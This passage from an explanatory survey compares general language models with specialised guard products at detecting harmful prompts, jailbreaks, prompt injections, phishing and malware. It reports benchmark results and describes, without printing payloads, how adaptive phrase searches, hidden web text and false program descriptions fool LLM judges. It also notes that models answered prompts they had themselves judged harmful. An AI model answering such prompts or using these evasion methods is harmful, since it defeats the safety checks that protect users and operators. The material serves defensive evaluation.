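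Jev does not fill this gap, because the same version of it handled all four tasks, as the general models did.

### An early comparison from 2025

General models clearly outperformed specialised products on BELLS, an older benchmark for systems that screen prompts for misuse. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced it in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. In early 2025 they compared five specialised products with six general models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The prompts included 990 direct ones, some of them harmless or borderline, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques.

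| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts in jailbreaks caught | Direct harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the published table, since the paper's results by harm type show LLM Guard catching almost no direct requests. The table above switches them back.

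All six general models, including three not shown here, ranked above all five products on the benchmark's overall score. Direct harmful prompts and jailbreaks each make up a quarter of that score, and avoiding false alarms makes up half. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends mainly on general ability. They call this a "bitter lesson", after the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones.

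But LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not plainly worded harmful questions, which an operator might leave to the chatbot's own refusals. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard caught more than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large did, but fewer than GPT-4. Mariaccia and colleagues reject splitting the work between filter and chatbot because they regard misuse detection as a single ability to tell harmful content from harmless content. Their test suits a buyer who wants one filter for everything, but it doesn't measure how well a specialised product does its own job.

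The specialised products also had problems with the task they were built for. Some recognised elaborate jailbreaks but missed requests in simple encodings, which suggests they had learned what familiar attacks look like. NeMo, the best of the five, was really an LLM judge that ran GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt.

The general models were more reliable at identifying harmful prompts than at refusing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had separately identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a general model only to classify a request can therefore produce a safer decision than relying on it to refuse.

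### The larger comparison in 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and produced a more even result. Its content moderation prompts were undisguised and either clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The best specialised system for screening requests, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The difference in detection could be due to chance. Specialised systems were typically about five times faster.

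Waibl and colleagues also wrote in their abstract that specialised systems were about ten times cheaper for this task. In the full paper, they attribute cost more to how an operator runs a system than to its type.

General models did better on jailbreaks. They had the higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets, and a median false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised systems. Lakera Guard had the highest average detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it mostly detects the wording. Ordinary users seldom word harmless questions this way, so the false positive rate in normal use should be much lower, but people writing fiction or role-playing can produce similar text.

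Specialised systems were best at detecting prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. This comparison was unfair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harmful content, not injections. When Li and colleagues asked LLM judges directly about injected instructions, the judges caught 95% to 98%, although on different data. A general model can change tasks with a new prompt, but its result then depends on whether the prompt specifies the right task.

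Newer or larger general models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. They rarely caught more jailbreaks and sometimes caught fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose by only about one percentage point.

*BELLS-O* also showed how a test can accidentally favour one family of models. A small Mistral model scored about 97% in the first run, far ahead of the others. Another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was recognising that model's style. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

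### Detecting new attacks and resisting an attacker

*BELLS-O* used only static attacks. It excluded jailbreaks that software optimises against a particular target, so that the prompts would be equally relevant to every system. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system recognises varied attacks, some of which may be unlike its training examples, but not how well it resists an adaptive attacker.

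PIGuard did well against the ordinary attacks in *BELLS-O*, but the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against it 71% of the time. A buyer who saw only one of these results might mistake PIGuard for a nearly complete defence or underestimate its value against ordinary attackers.

Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive test. For each of 50 harmful requests, an automated search added phrases one at a time and kept those that moved the judge closer to letting the request through. With at most eight queries per request, the search succeeded five times against Jev and 11 times against GPT-6 Astra. When it had access only to the judge's final decision, it succeeded four times against Jev and 14 times against GPT-6 Astra. On 50 phishing emails, it succeeded six or seven times against Jev and 13 to 20 times against GPT-6 Astra.

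These results suggest that Jev is more robust, but the search used only nine phrases, and most came from attacks already known to work on LLM judges, which gave Jev an advantage. Eight queries are also very few for an attacker who can run the entire search against Jev for about five cents.

Studies aimed at Jev have found more weaknesses. *JevAdvBench* (2026) attacks only decisions that Jev gets right beforehand. Li and colleagues cite its finding that an unsupported opinion, without any command, changed 12.1% of decisions. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that an automated search found short texts that reverse decisions on many different inputs. Neither study ran the same tests on LLM judges, so we don't know whether Jev is easier to attack in these ways than they are.

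### Text aimed at the judge

Unlike a malware detector such as EMBER, a general model used as a security detector may treat claims in the item it is checking as true or follow instructions in it.

Direct commands have had limited success against recent LLM judges. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 phishing emails with such a command added. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%. These figures include any phishing that the models would have missed anyway. GPT-4o and Grok-3 made errors on 5% and 12% of emails without the command, so the command may have had little effect.

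A second experiment suggests that adding commands to a phishing email can make a model more likely to catch it. Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite 189 phishing emails in a more professional style. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails and GPT-4o missed 4.2%. When the researchers added six kinds of misleading instruction, those rates fell to 2.9% and 1.1%, and the added text may itself have looked suspicious. Grok-3's rate, however, rose from zero to 1.6%. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, which its tables do not support.

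Phishing websites give an attacker more places to put such text, because an LLM may read parts of a page that visitors never see. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) found that leading models remained vulnerable in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. Even without causing a wrong verdict, an attack could succeed by making the model refuse to answer, return an answer that other software can't read, or waste time and computing power. A classifier that can output only a score can't fail in the first two ways. Koide and colleagues reduced the attacks' success rate by telling the model to distrust the page, giving it a list of companies' genuine web addresses, and rejecting badly formed answers.

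LLM judges have been much more vulnerable to a plausible explanation than to a command. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ALIBI* by adding a false account of each program's purpose to Windows malware. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 35 of 50 malicious files before the change, but called 30 of those 35 benign afterward. Direct commands in the same files changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. Check Point Research also found that a command failed against two OpenAI models.

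Other models resisted the attack better. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 altered files benign, though they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious. Those counts probably overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers chose the files based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro appears to have already rated nine of its 25 as only suspicious before the attack.

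A new prompt only partly corrected Gemini's errors. When Choi and colleagues told the model to treat a file's description of itself as an unverified claim, the number of files it classified as benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15. They recommend that ordinary software first check such claims, for example by verifying a program's digital signature, and give the model the result so that it has less reason to rely on what an attacker wrote.

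Some of the altered files also got past Windows Defender, a conventional product. It had detected 39 of the original 50 files, but missed 10 of those 39 after they were altered. Defender could not interpret the false account, so the attack was less successful than against Gemini, but the added material still changed other features that Defender's detection relied on.
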